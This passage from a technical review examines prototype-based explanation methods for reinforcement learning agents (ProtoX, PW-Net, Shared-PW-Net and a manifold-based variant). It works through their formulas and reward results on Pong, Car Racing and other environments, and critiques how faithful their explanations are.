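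A later test kept the opponent visible but held its paddle still while the ball travelled towards the agent. This should not make the game harder. The scores below come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). The lowest possible score is −21, for losing every point, and the highest is 21.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent holds still |
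|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Most of the agents had depended on the opponent's movement, but IMPALA apparently depended on it much less or not at all, so agents can win at ordinary Pong for different reasons. Across 15 games with one modification each, human players improved on 13, while most agents' scores dropped sharply.

Ragodos and colleagues trained their Pong agent with PPO, using the same software library as Delfosse and colleagues. Their agent may well have watched the opponent too, but the fidelity of 95% doesn't show whether it did. An imitator that used the ball and one that used the opponent's paddle would both agree with the agent on nearly every recorded state. The two imitators could even have the same prototypes. A prototype for moving up would show the ball and the opponent's paddle both near the top, and most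 people would conclude that the agent had followed the ball.

Holding the opponent still would distinguish between the two explanations. If the agent then missed the ball while ProtoX predicted the right move, ProtoX would be using different information from the agent. More generally, de Haan and colleagues argue that finding the true causes of an expert's actions requires intervening, such as by switching the brake light on and watching what the driver does.

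Methods that reduce causal confusion in imitators don't necessarily help when the imitator is meant to explain an agent. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) trains imitators to attend equally to all the objects on screen, which improved their play in many Atari games. But if a Pong agent relies on the opponent's paddle, a good explanation should show that flaw, and an imitator trained this way would hide it.

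### The Mario agent that never jumps

To show that ProtoX can diagnose mistakes, Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumps and always dies when it runs into the first Goomba, a small walking enemy. They trained ProtoX on the agent's recorded play and examined a state in which Mario was about to hit the Goomba. The most similar prototype was a state from the start of the level, where nothing is in Mario's way.

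They then made an importance map by covering one patch of the prototype at a time and measuring how much its similarity to the current state changed. Only the blue sky seemed to matter, and they concluded that the agent behaves badly because it looks at nothing else. For comparison, they gave the same state to a ProtoX trained on a good agent. It selected a prototype in which Mario jumps and hits a brick to kill a Goomba, and the map highlighted the area around Mario.

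The prototype shows that the bad agent does the same thing in front of a Goomba as on open ground, and the recording confirms this. The claim about the sky is much weaker, because the map measures similarity in ProtoX's latent space and was calculated without using the agent's own network.

The bright sky has other plausible explanations. ProtoX had little need to detect Goombas, since this agent never jumped to avoid them. ProtoX's encoder had also learned partly by reconstructing whole screens, and the sky fills much of a Mario screen. The agent's failure to jump may have been unrelated to what it saw. If its training had left out the jump button, for example, it would have run into the Goomba even if its network had detected it clearly.

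Atrey and colleagues advise treating heat maps as hypotheses, and their advice applies here. One could change only the colour of the sky and see whether the agent acts differently. If it did not, the sky would be a poor explanation of its behaviour. Changing the Goomba in the same way would show whether the agent responds to it.

### Limits of learning from recordings

These tests require someone to give the agent an altered screen, which ProtoX was designed to avoid. Ragodos and colleagues chose behavioural cloning because, unlike many other imitation methods, it doesn't require running a policy in the environment during training or knowing how the environment changes from step to step. They argue that these requirements are often impossible to meet in practice. For example, a company might release recordings of an agent but not the agent itself. De Haan and colleagues point out that experiments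 can also be dangerous, such as putting a human driver into situations that an imitator might meet.

ProtoX can use recordings alone to summarise what an agent does and in which situations, and its fidelity supports that use. To find out which features of the screen cause an action, researchers need at least to be able to show the agent new images, though they do not need access to its weights.

Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that people need to know the game to understand the prototypes. In Seaquest, the agent had learned to anticipate enemies and shoot before they appeared on the screen. Some prototypes for firing therefore show the submarine shooting at nothing, and nothing in them shows that an enemy is about to arrive. The agent acts only on the latest few frames, so either something in those frames triggers the shot or the agent fires by default in that position, and the prototype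 image doesn't show which.

A prototype that looks clear can still be hard to interpret. Ragodos and colleagues describe one Seaquest prototype for moving up as a scenario in which the submarine surfaces for oxygen, with rescued divers on board and no enemies ahead. They overlaid the 60 states most similar to this prototype to see what they had in common. The submarine was always in roughly the same place, but the amount of air and the number of rescued divers varied. This suggests that ProtoX relied more on position than on oxygen, at least for this prototype.

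The researchers also note that some of the remaining prototypes are redundant. Merging removes only exact duplicates, so two neighbouring frames of the same jump can both remain. They did not test whether the explanations helped people, so the evidence for ProtoX is its fidelity and their own reading of examples.

Even with better prototypes, the imitator would still differ from the agent. PW-Net, described in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, instead makes the agent itself choose its actions through prototypes.

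## PW-Net: a policy that must act through human-chosen prototypes, 2023

Eoin Kenny, Mycal Tucker and Julie Shah presented PW-Net (Prototype-Wrapper Network) at ICLR 2023. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, they took a trained agent and replaced the last layer of its network, which turns the embedding of a state into an action. The new layer compares the state with a few examples that people have chosen as prototypes, and computes the action from those comparisons. Like ProtoX, PW-Net learns by imitating a trained agent, but it then acts in the agent's place, so its explanations describe the network that chooses the actions.

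### From a state to an action

The method suits any agent whose network ends in a linear layer. The policy of such an agent has the form

$$\pi_{\text{bb}}(s) = W f_{\text{enc}}(s) + b$$

where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the last layer. PW-Net keeps the encoder and discards $W$ and $b$. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, describe the steps that follow.

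The encoder turns the current state $s$ into an embedding $z$. Each prototype has its own small network, $h_{i,j}$, which converts the embedding into a vector for that comparison alone:

$$z_{i,j} = h_{i,j}(z)$$

Here $i$ indexes the actions and $j$ indexes the prototypes of each action. The networks are usually called projection networks, but they are unrelated to the projection step in ProtoPNet and ProtoX. Because the networks are separate, the comparison with a left-turn prototype can use different parts of the embedding from the comparison with a braking prototype.

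The prototype goes through the same encoder and projection network. If $s_{i,j}$ is the recorded state that people chose, its vector is $p_{i,j} = h_{i,j}(f_{\text{enc}}(s_{i,j}))$. PW-Net converts the squared distance $d^2$ between $z_{i,j}$ and $p_{i,j}$ into a similarity score with ProtoPNet's formula, $\text{sim}(z_{i,j}, p_{i,j}) = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$.

With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.0001, a squared distance of 0 gives a score of about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69. At 10 the score is only 0.1. It never becomes negative, so a prototype can count against an action only if its weight is negative. The last step is a weighted sum for each action:

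$$a'_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\, \text{sim}(z_{i,j}, p_{i,j})$$

The weight $W'_{i,j}$ sets how strongly the prototype affects the action, and in which direction.

### Computing a steering command

In Car Racing, the agent earns reward for driving a simulated car round a track as fast as possible without leaving the road. It acts on images and simultaneously controls steering, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the strength of acceleration and braking. The PW-Net code documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, lists four driving concepts as prototypes: a left turn, a right turn, accelerating and braking.

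Steering needs two of these prototypes. Suppose the right turn has a weight of +1 and the left turn a weight of −1, so the result is the right-turn similarity minus the left-turn similarity. This difference can exceed 1, so the example passes it through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. Borzillo and colleagues do this for steering in their own version of PW-Net. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, also used weights of +1 and −1, to combine a charging and a discharging prototype into one battery command. The distances in this example are invented.

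| Situation | Squared distance to right turn (similarity) | Squared distance to left turn (similarity) | Difference | Steering command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the right-turn prototype | 0 (9.21) | 1 (0.69) | 8.52 | 1.00 |
| Sharp right bend | 0.1 (2.40) | 1 (0.69) | 1.70 | 0.94 |
| Slight right bend | 0.4 (1.25) | 1 (0.69) | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Straight road | 1 (0.69) | 1 (0.69) | 0 | 0 |
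| Right bend followed at once by a left bend | 0.1 (2.40) | 0.1 (2.40) | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp left bend | 1 (0.69) | 0.1 (2.40) | −1.70 | −0.94 |

The car steers straight ahead both on the straight road and at the double bend, but the straight road resembles neither turn closely, while the double bend resembles both. A person who saw only the command would miss this difference. The raw scores can also be misleading. Between the top two rows, the similarity to a right turn falls from 9.21 to 2.40, but the steering hardly changes.

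With four prototypes, a full explanation of one moment's driving consists of four pictures and four numbers, far fewer than ProtoX needs.

### What people set by hand and what training changes

People choose the recorded states that serve as prototypes and set the weights $W'$. Training updates only the projection networks, leaving the chosen states, $W'$ and the encoder unchanged.

PW-Net learns by behavioural cloning, which reduces the difference between its action and the original agent's recorded one. In the version by Xiong and colleagues, each prototype's recorded state stays the same, but the projection networks change during training, so the algorithm recomputes the prototypes' vectors for every batch. It stores the final vectors for use after training. PW-Net needs no projection step, because its prototypes are real examples from the start.

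PW-Net, like other imitators, can match the recorded actions closely and still play badly. Unlike ProtoX, it has to play, so its main test is the reward it earns.

### Reward compared with the original agents

Kenny, Tucker and Shah concluded that PW-Net performs no worse than the black-box agents it wraps. They tested it on Car Racing and Pong, where the agent acts on images, and on BipedalWalker and Lunar Lander, where it receives physical quantities such as positions and speeds. They also tested PW-Net\*, a variant that learns its prototypes.

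The scores below come from a later comparison by Vamshi and Yang (2026), *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. For Car Racing and Pong, they retested the original agents but reused the PW-Net scores reported by Kenny, Tucker and Shah, because those scores depended on prototypes that people had picked. They retrained PW-Net for the other two environments.

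| Environment | Original agent | PW-Net | PW-Net\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 ± 0.85 | 220.72 ± 0.34 | −10.23 ± 2.20 |
| Pong | 12.07 ± 0.39 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 8.64 ± 1.27 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.32 ± 0.21 | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 197.85 ± 52.19 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 ± 1.08 | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 131.01 ± 89.52 |

PW-Net matched the original agent in Car Racing and Lunar Lander, and came within 1.3% of it in BipedalWalker. It did somewhat worse in Pong, scoring 11% less than the agent. Borzillo and colleagues also tested the original Pong agent and got 11.94, and PW-Net's score is about 10% below that. Both comparisons use an older PW-Net score and a new run of the agent, so different test conditions may account for part of the gap. Borzillo and colleagues found that PW-Net chose the same action as the agent in 89% of Pong states, and most of its different choices evidently did little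 harm.

VIPER's decision trees are another kind of readable policy. Vamshi and Yang report that the trees scored −92 in BipedalWalker and −423 in Lunar Lander, so they could not control the walker or the lander.

Results outside games are less uniform. Xiong and colleagues applied PW-Net to a solar power plant that stores energy in a battery and as hydrogen, and buys and sells electricity as the price changes. In three of their four versions of the problem, PW-Net earned about as much as the original agent or slightly more. In the version with both kinds of storage and all their costs, PW-Net earned 7.43 and the original agent earned 12.42. The standard error was 3.25, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to check the reward again whenever someone wraps a new agent in PW-Net.

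PW-Net\* did worse than PW-Net in all four environments. The size of the gap depends on the implementation, since Borzillo and colleagues got 112 for PW-Net\* in Car Racing instead of −10. PW-Net\* differs from PW-Net in three ways: it learns its prototypes, it learns the weights from prototypes to actions, and it has one projection network for all prototypes instead of one for each. Any of these could have lowered its scores, so the results don't show that people choose better prototypes than training does.

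### Is PW-Net interpretable by design?

Kenny, Tucker and Shah call PW-Net "interpretable-by-design" because it must use its prototypes to act. The description is plainly true in one respect, since anyone who knows the similarities can calculate the action from them by arithmetic, which a heat map does not allow. At the slight right bend in the example, removing the left-turn prototype would raise the difference from 0.56 to 1.25 and the steering command from 0.51 to 0.85.

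Later researchers disagree about how to classify PW-Net's interpretability. Xiong and colleagues call it pre-hoc, meaning built in from the start, while Vamshi and Yang call it post-hoc, meaning added to a finished model. Each label fits a different part of the network. The last layer is built to compute actions from prototypes, but the encoder comes from a black-box agent trained without them, and its embeddings are no easier to interpret than before.

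The projection networks are hard to interpret too. Borzillo and colleagues describe each as a single linear layer, but the code's documentation describes small networks with several layers. Even a single layer mixes roughly a hundred numbers that have no assigned meaning. PW-Net can therefore show that a state is similar to the right-turn prototype, but not which image features made it similar.

In Pong, this leaves the same ambiguity as with ProtoX, because a prototype match that seems to depend on the ball may depend on the opponent's paddle. The original Pong agent learned with a variant of DQN, and the DQN agent tested by Blüml and colleagues relied on the opponent's movement. If PW-Net's encoder came from an agent with this weakness, PW-Net would probably inherit it, and its display would not show it.

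Another difficulty is that training checks only the final action. A steering command of about 0.5 requires the two similarities to differ by about 0.55. They could be 1.25 for the right turn and 0.69 for the left, or 2.40 and 1.85. A person would read the first pair as a weak resemblance to a right turn, and the second as a strong resemblance to both turns. The original agent's recorded command is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which reading is correct. The projection networks have to fit thousands of states at once, which must narrow the possibilities, but it is hard to say by how much.

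In the extreme case, the similarities might contain nothing except the action itself. According to the formula for $\pi_{\text{bb}}$, the original agent's steering command is already a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. A linear projection network could learn to keep this one sum and drop everything else. The squared distance would then be

$$d^2 = k\,(a - a_p)^2$$

where $a$ is the original agent's command in the current state, $a_p$ is its command in the prototype, and $k$ is a constant. Take a right-turn prototype with a command of 1, a left-turn prototype with a command of −1, and $k = 4$. With the same weights and tanh as before, an original command of 0.25 would come out as 0.22, a command of 0.5 as 0.53, and a command of 0.75 as 0.91.

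Such a PW-Net would copy the agent's steering fairly well, and every similarity it displayed would be a true cause of its action. But calling the state similar to a right turn would mean only that the original agent would steer about as far to the right in both, so the explanation would just restate the action. The training loss does not rule this out. One could check a trained PW-Net for this by plotting each similarity against the original agent's command. If the command alone predicted the similarity, the prototype's picture would add very little.

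Two of PW-Net's inventors later helped develop CW-Net, which uses named types of traffic scenario in place of individual prototypes and has a related limit. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) argue that CW-Net's explanations are causally faithful because its decisions depend only on the scenario types it assigns, but they acknowledge that it cannot explain why it assigns a particular type. PW-Net at least shows a picture that a person can compare with the current state, though the person still has to guess which features matter.

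An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual causes of an action. PW-Net's explanations are faithful about its last step, but they don't cover the earlier steps, which determine what counts as similar. This is still an improvement on a black-box agent, because a person can catch some errors from the similarities alone, without knowing their cause. For example, something has gone wrong if the similarity to a left turn is high while the car approaches a right bend.

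### Why people choose the prototypes, and what it costs

Kenny, Tucker and Shah wanted prototypes that people would recognise. A learned prototype may be a state that shows several things at once, such as a car braking and turning while it slides off the road. A person can instead pick a clear example of a turn and give it a name others will understand. With PW-Net, people in their user study were better at judging when to trust the agent than with standard explanations or none.

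Fixing the weights by hand has the same purpose. Xiong and colleagues explain that learned weights could tie one prototype to several actions, some of them undesirable. For example, if training gave the left-turn prototype a large weight for acceleration, its name would no longer describe its effect. With fixed weights, that prototype affects only the steering.

A prototype can draw on a lot of human knowledge. For the energy system, the researchers illustrated discharging the battery with a state they designed themselves, which had a high electricity price, little solar power and a full battery. Anyone who understands the business can see why selling makes sense in that state. If the trained network rated a very different state as similar to this one, an operator would have good reason to question the rating.

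It is less clear that choosing prototypes by hand improves the reward. In Vamshi and Yang's tests, prototypes at the centres of clusters did badly, scoring −19.47 in Pong, close to the lowest possible score. But they also ran PW-Net in two new environments without hand-picked prototypes, using the average of each action's embeddings instead, and it scored about the same as the original agent (74,980 against 74,931 in HumanoidStandup, and −84.67 against −85.54 in Acrobot). Since the projection networks can adapt to the prototypes they receive, a good reward is weak evidence that the prototypes are good examples. The main benefit of choosing them by hand should be in helping people understand the agent.

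That benefit requires an expert who knows the task to decide which concepts it involves, search the recordings for a clear example of each, and set the weights. Vamshi and Yang object that such prototypes take a lot of work to acquire, are hard to scale, and lack consistency from one environment to another. They ran into the last problem in their own comparison, where they copied the published Car Racing and Pong scores because they could not faithfully reproduce the human choices behind them.

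Choosing prototypes by hand is manageable for Car Racing, which has four familiar concepts, and most people can recognise a left turn from a picture. It is harder for BipedalWalker and Lunar Lander, because their states are lists of numbers. For these, Vamshi and Yang defined an idealised action, with one control at full strength and the others at zero, and took the closest recorded example. Each example is a real state, but nobody has judged whether it is a good illustration. HumanoidStandup has 17 controls for the joints of a simulated body. One prototype for each direction of each control would make 34, and an expert would have to recognise each one from a long list of numbers.

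## Learning the prototypes instead of choosing them by hand, 2023 to 2026

PW-Net\* is a variant of PW-Net that learns its prototypes, so experts don't have to choose them, but it earns less reward. From 2023, researchers looked for ways to learn prototypes without losing reward. By 2026, they were also looking for ways to do this in agents that use prototypes from the start of training.

### Shared-PW-Net: a common pool of prototypes

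In 2023 Borzillo and colleagues introduced Shared-PW-Net. Like PW-Net, it keeps the encoder of a trained agent and learns to copy the agent's actions. But it has a single projection network, and it also learns the prototypes and their weights.

All actions share one pool of prototypes, an idea from an image classifier called ProtoPool. Each action has a fixed number of slots, and training determines which prototype fills each slot. The same prototype, such as a sharp bend, could fill one slot for steering and another for braking. The best version for Car Racing had six prototypes and two slots each for steering, acceleration and braking.

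Gradient descent can't easily learn to pick one prototype from a pool, because a small change in the network's preferences usually leaves the pick unchanged and so gives no hint of which way to move. Shared-PW-Net therefore starts each slot with a blend of all the prototypes and gradually turns the blend into a choice. A slot holds a score $q_i$ for each of the $M$ prototypes, and a formula called Gumbel-Softmax converts the scores into shares:

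$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((q_i + \eta_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp\big((q_m + \eta_m)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature and the $\eta$ values are random numbers. The slot's similarity to the current state is the average of the prototypes' similarities, weighted by these shares.

Suppose a slot's scores for three prototypes are 2, 1 and 0 before random numbers are added. At a temperature of 1, these scores give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, so all three prototypes affect the action and training can adjust them all. At a temperature of 0.2, the leading prototype gets more than 99%. Shared-PW-Net lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.001 over 30 passes through the data, after which each slot in effect uses one prototype. The random numbers let training try alternatives. For example, adding 0.2 to the leading score and 1.5 to the next reverses their order.

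Two slots of the same action could still choose the same prototype, which would waste one of them. A further loss term discourages this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\langle q_i, q_j \rangle}{\lVert q_i \rVert\, \lVert q_j \rVert}$$

In this formula, $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the complete lists of shares for two slots. Each pair adds 0 if the slots use different prototypes and 1 if they use the same one.

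The prototypes start from positions found by k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups and returns the centre of each. For each action, Borzillo and colleagues gathered the states in which the agent performed it and divided them into as many groups as the action has slots. In Car Racing the agent uses all its controls at once, so they counted a state towards a control if the size of the command exceeded that control's average. For steering this threshold is probably low, because left and right commands partly cancel in the average, so many nearly straight stretches may have counted as steering.

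After the first ten passes, Shared-PW-Net projects its prototypes onto recorded states every second pass, so a person can look at them.

### Reward and copying error

Borzillo and colleagues tested each method on 30 episodes for each of 15 random seeds. The copying error in the table is the mean squared difference between a method's driving commands and the original agent's. PW-Net\*\* is the same as PW-Net\* except that it projects its prototypes during training, on Shared-PW-Net's schedule.

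| Method | Car Racing reward | Car Racing copying error | Pong reward | Pong fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 ± 0.41 | 0.44 | 13.03 ± 0.74 | 88.1% |
| PW-Net | 218.57 ± 0.08 | 0.06 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 88.9% |
| PW-Net\* | 112.05 ± 0.30 | 343.80 | 8.85 ± 1.69 | 84.8% |
| PW-Net\*\* | 111.97 ± 0.35 | 2.88 | 9.97 ± 0.84 | 81.7% |
| Original agent | 218.41 ± 3.00 | – | 11.94 ± 0.16 | – |

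In Car Racing, Shared-PW-Net, PW-Net and the original agent scored within a point of each other, but Shared-PW-Net's copying error was about seven times PW-Net's. This matters little if Shared-PW-Net is going to replace the original agent, since its explanations describe its own driving. PW-Net is better suited to studying the original agent because it copies that agent more closely.

The copying error also predicts reward poorly. A version of Shared-PW-Net with four prototypes and random starting positions had an error of 4.14 and a reward of 211.48, while PW-Net\*\* had a smaller error of 2.88 but a reward of only 111.97. Because the error is an average, it does not distinguish many harmless differences from a few that put the car on the grass.

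In Pong, the best of eight versions of Shared-PW-Net, the one given in the table, scored about a point more than the agent it had copied. The eight averaged 12.5, with the lowest at 11.84, so the lead over the agent is small. All eight beat PW-Net's 10.72.

Borzillo and colleagues credit both the slots and the k-means starting positions for the improvement over PW-Net\* and PW-Net\*\*. Their results are much stronger evidence for the slots. With random starting positions, the four versions they tried in Car Racing scored between 211 and 219, roughly 100 points more than PW-Net\*\*. Starting from k-means raised all four scores by less than 8 points each. In Pong, it raised two scores and lowered two. The main benefit of k-means in Car Racing seems to be reliability, since the versions whose scores had varied most between seeds became steady.

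### What sharing does to a prototype's meaning

One version for Car Racing had six prototypes to fill nine slots, three for each control, so some prototypes were used more than once. Borzillo and colleagues describe one of them as a left turn when they discuss steering. It also fills a slot for acceleration, where they describe the prototypes as showing a straight road or one without pronounced curves. A gentle left bend would fit both descriptions, but a person who saw only the label "left turn" would not expect the prototype to make the car accelerate.

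The two right-turn prototypes also fill slots for braking. A driver may brake for sharp right bends and accelerate through gentle left ones, so the sharing could reflect how the agent drives. But sharing removes a safeguard in PW-Net, whose hand-set weights let a turning prototype affect only the steering. A shared pool gives people fewer prototypes to learn, but they have to read the weights to know what each one does.

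### Finding one typical state for each action

Vamshi and Yang suspected that PW-Net\* does badly because it has to learn its prototypes and copy the agent at the same time. Their March 2026 method therefore finds the prototypes first, automatically choosing one recorded state for each class of action. It then trains an ordinary PW-Net with those prototypes fixed and with weights that people still set.

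To find the states, the method runs the trained agent and records an embedding and an action at each step. A single linear layer, $h$, reduces each embedding from roughly 100 numbers to 50. Each class of action has a proxy, a trainable vector of 50 numbers that starts at random. Training moves each proxy toward the states of its class, and the recorded state nearest to the proxy then becomes the prototype.

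Two losses shape this smaller space. The proxy-anchor loss gathers the states of each class around their proxy and keeps other states away from it. If $d(z, \theta)$ is the distance from $h(z)$ to proxy $\theta$, $Z_\theta^+$ holds the states of the proxy's own class and $Z_\theta^-$ holds all the others, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PA}} = \frac{1}{|\Theta_+|} \sum_{\theta \in \Theta_+} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{z \in Z_\theta^+} e^{\alpha (d(z,\theta) - \epsilon)}\Big) + \frac{1}{|\Theta|} \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{z \in Z_\theta^-} e^{-\alpha (d(z,\theta) - \epsilon)}\Big)$$

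$\Theta$ is the set of all proxies, and $\Theta_+$ contains those whose class appears in the current batch. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite signs in both exponents. This is presumably a misprint, because those signs would push states away from their own proxy, whereas Vamshi and Yang describe pulling them towards it.

Each state should lie within a margin $\epsilon$ of its own proxy, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the worst cases. If $\alpha$ is 10 and two states of the same class lie at distances of 0.3 and 0.6 from their proxy, the pull on the farther state is about 20 times as strong ($e^{3}$).

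By itself, this loss could squeeze each class into a ball and lose the relations among its states. For example, the states of a car in a bend vary smoothly with the sharpness of the bend and the car's position on the road. In latent space, these states might form a curved surface, or manifold, and the average of its points can lie well off the surface, where there are no real states.

The manifold loss preserves this structure by approximating the surface with small flat pieces. The algorithm picks a random state from a batch of 128, gathers a few of its nearest neighbours, and then tries to add more, one at a time. After each addition, it uses principal component analysis to find the three-dimensional flat piece that best fits the group. It keeps the new state only if the piece still reproduces every state in the group with a quality of at least 90%.

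For two states, let $o$ be the distance from one of them to the other's flat piece, measured at a right angle, and let $p$ be the remaining distance along the piece. Their similarity is

$$s' = \frac{1}{(1 + o^2)^{N_\alpha}\,(1 + p)^{N_\beta}}$$

and $s$ is its average over both directions. The loss compares $s$ with distances in the smaller space:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}} = \sum_{i,j} \big(\delta\,(1 - s(z_i, z_j)) - \lVert h(z_i) - h(z_j) \rVert\big)^2$$

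With $N_\alpha = 4$, $N_\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, which are all values that appear in the experiments, a state 1 unit from a given state along that state's flat piece has a similarity to it of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and the network should place it 0.59 units away. A state 1 unit straight off the piece has a similarity of $1/16$, and the network should place it 1.88 units away. The network therefore keeps states on the same surface together and moves nearby states off the surface farther away.

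Training for 200 passes takes about seven hours on one graphics processor, or two hours with parallel computation. In Car Racing, the classes are acceleration, braking, left and right, the same four concepts that people chose for PW-Net.

### What is lost when actions become classes

The proxy-anchor loss requires a class label for each state. In Pong, the class is the agent's action. In Car Racing, the agent steers, accelerates and brakes by varying amounts, so Vamshi and Yang label each state with the control that has the largest value, ignoring its sign. They first pass the values through a sigmoid function, which maps them to the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid preserves the order of the values, so it doesn't change the class.

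The commands in these examples are invented.

| Acceleration | Braking | Left | Right | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | Acceleration |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | Right |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | Left |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Acceleration |

The action in the top row is a fairly strong left turn, but it falls into the same class as driving at full speed on a straight road. The action in the row labelled "Left" involves hardly any steering. If an agent keeps accelerating through most bends, many of its turns will count as acceleration, and the state nearest to the acceleration proxy could show a bend. An expert choosing prototypes by hand would reject that state, because each prototype was meant to show only one action.

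In BipedalWalker and HumanoidStandup, this procedure also puts strong forward and backward pushes on a joint in the same class, whereas Car Racing has separate classes for left and right. HumanoidStandup therefore needs only 17 prototypes instead of 34, but each shows its joint being pushed in only one direction. PW-Net's similarity scores are never negative, so a single prototype can't move a joint both ways. The opposite push has to come from a negative weight on another joint's prototype, which is hard to interpret as an explanation.

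Vamshi and Yang say they want to capture the dominant kinds of behaviour rather than reconstruct every action, and point out that the reward does not fall. But reward is not a sensitive test of the classes, because PW-Net learns to copy the agent's original continuous commands when it trains with the finished prototypes, and its projection networks can recover distinctions that the classes left out. Listing the full command recorded with each chosen prototype would be a more direct check. If the steering command recorded with the acceleration prototype were near zero, the prototype's label would be fair.

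### Rewards in six environments

Vamshi and Yang trained the second stage five times in each environment and ran 30 simulations each time. Only Car Racing and Pong use images.

| Environment | Original agent | Manifold method | PW-Net | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 ± 0.85 | 220.91 ± 0.85 | 220.72 ± 0.34 | −1.56 ± 0.81 |
| Pong | 12.07 ± 0.39 | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | −19.47 ± 2.49 |
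| BipedalWalker | 312.32 ± 0.21 | 312.10 ± 0.17 | 308.27 ± 3.41 | −105.68 ± 0.54 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 ± 1.08 | 218.01 ± 1.47 | 216.38 ± 1.69 | −423.41 ± 97.85 |
| HumanoidStandup | 74,931 ± 838 | 75,113 ± 840 | 74,980 ± 817 | – |
| Acrobot | −85.54 ± 3.37 | −83.12 ± 2.39 | −84.67 ± 2.42 | – |

The manifold method matched or slightly exceeded the original agent in every environment except BipedalWalker, where it scored 0.22 lower. Most of its differences from PW-Net are too small to be meaningful. The exception is Pong, where the manifold method scored 14.96, the original agent 12.07 and PW-Net 10.72.

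Surprisingly, the copy beats the original agent by almost 3 points. Vamshi and Yang suggest that a network that has to act through good prototypes can generalise better than the original. A simpler possibility is that copying smooths out some of the agent's erratic moves. Shared-PW-Net's smaller lead in Pong is consistent with both explanations. The agent scored 11.94 in one paper and 12.07 in the other, so the gap is probably not due to an unusually low measurement of the agent's score.

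Vamshi and Yang also used Pong to study their method's settings, which could have given the method an advantage in that game. However, they did not always choose the setting with the highest reward. For example, they used flat pieces with three dimensions, although reward fell steadily as the number of dimensions rose from two to eight.

Adding prototypes for each action raised the reward in Pong up to a point, after which the reward declined. In BipedalWalker, the reward rose and then levelled off. The proposed explanation for the decline is noise in image embeddings, which builds up as the number of prototypes grows. Shared-PW-Net showed no clear trend in Pong between six and ten prototypes, so the decline may depend on the method as much as on the images.

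### How fair the comparison with hand-picked prototypes is

Vamshi and Yang took PW-Net's scores for Car Racing and Pong from *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. Yet their own paper also states that every method ran with the same training settings and random seeds, so that only the choice of prototypes differed. Car Racing and Pong are the only two environments with images, so the paper has no controlled comparison of hand-picked and learned visual prototypes. Different training or test conditions could partly explain the gap of more than 4 points in Pong.

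The other four environments don't test human judgement either, because PW-Net's prototypes there were either the recorded states closest to an idealised action or the average embedding of each class. The best available comparison for images is therefore Borzillo and colleagues' result in Car Racing, 219.35 against 218.57. It shows that learning the prototypes need not reduce reward, but every reasonable method matches the original agent in this game.

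The results for plain k-means are mixed evidence that the choice of prototypes matters a great deal. This baseline, which uses the centres of clusters within each class of action as prototypes, failed in all four environments where Vamshi and Yang report a score. They left it out of HumanoidStandup and Acrobot because it had produced no meaningful policy there in early tests. Yet in those two environments, PW-Net reached the original agent's reward using the average of each class as its prototype, which is what k-means returns when it looks for one cluster.

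Something other than the position of the prototypes must therefore explain at least part of the failure. Shared-PW-Net also starts from k-means centres and does well. In the PW-Net code documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, k-means has its own script, which may lack the trained projection networks that let PW-Net adapt to whatever prototypes it receives. A useful baseline would be a PW-Net that uses one randomly chosen recorded state as the prototype for each action. If it earned as much reward as the others, researchers could not use reward to judge which prototypes are good. Neither Borzillo and colleagues nor Vamshi and Yang report such a test.

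### Two scores for PW-Net\*

PW-Net\*, the other baseline for learned prototypes, scored 112.05 in Car Racing in Borzillo and colleagues' paper and −10.23 in Vamshi and Yang's. Both papers used the same trained driving agent, so the agent can't be the cause of this large difference.

The two descriptions of PW-Net\* only partly match. In the earlier one, Borzillo and colleagues describe a version that projects its prototypes only once, at the end of training, and they mention no clustering or separation loss. In the later one, Vamshi and Yang describe prototypes that train on both losses while the network learns to act, but they do not say when projection takes place. The original code already included a script for PW-Net\*, so at least one of the two versions may have departed from it.

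In Pong the scores are close, at 8.85 and 8.64, which suggests that the versions are similar and that the gap in Car Racing comes from something specific to that task. Steering commands lie between −1 and 1, so the copying error of 343.80 probably comes from enormous values for acceleration or braking, which Shared-PW-Net's output function does not cap. With commands so far out of range, small details of the code could determine whether the car stays on the road.

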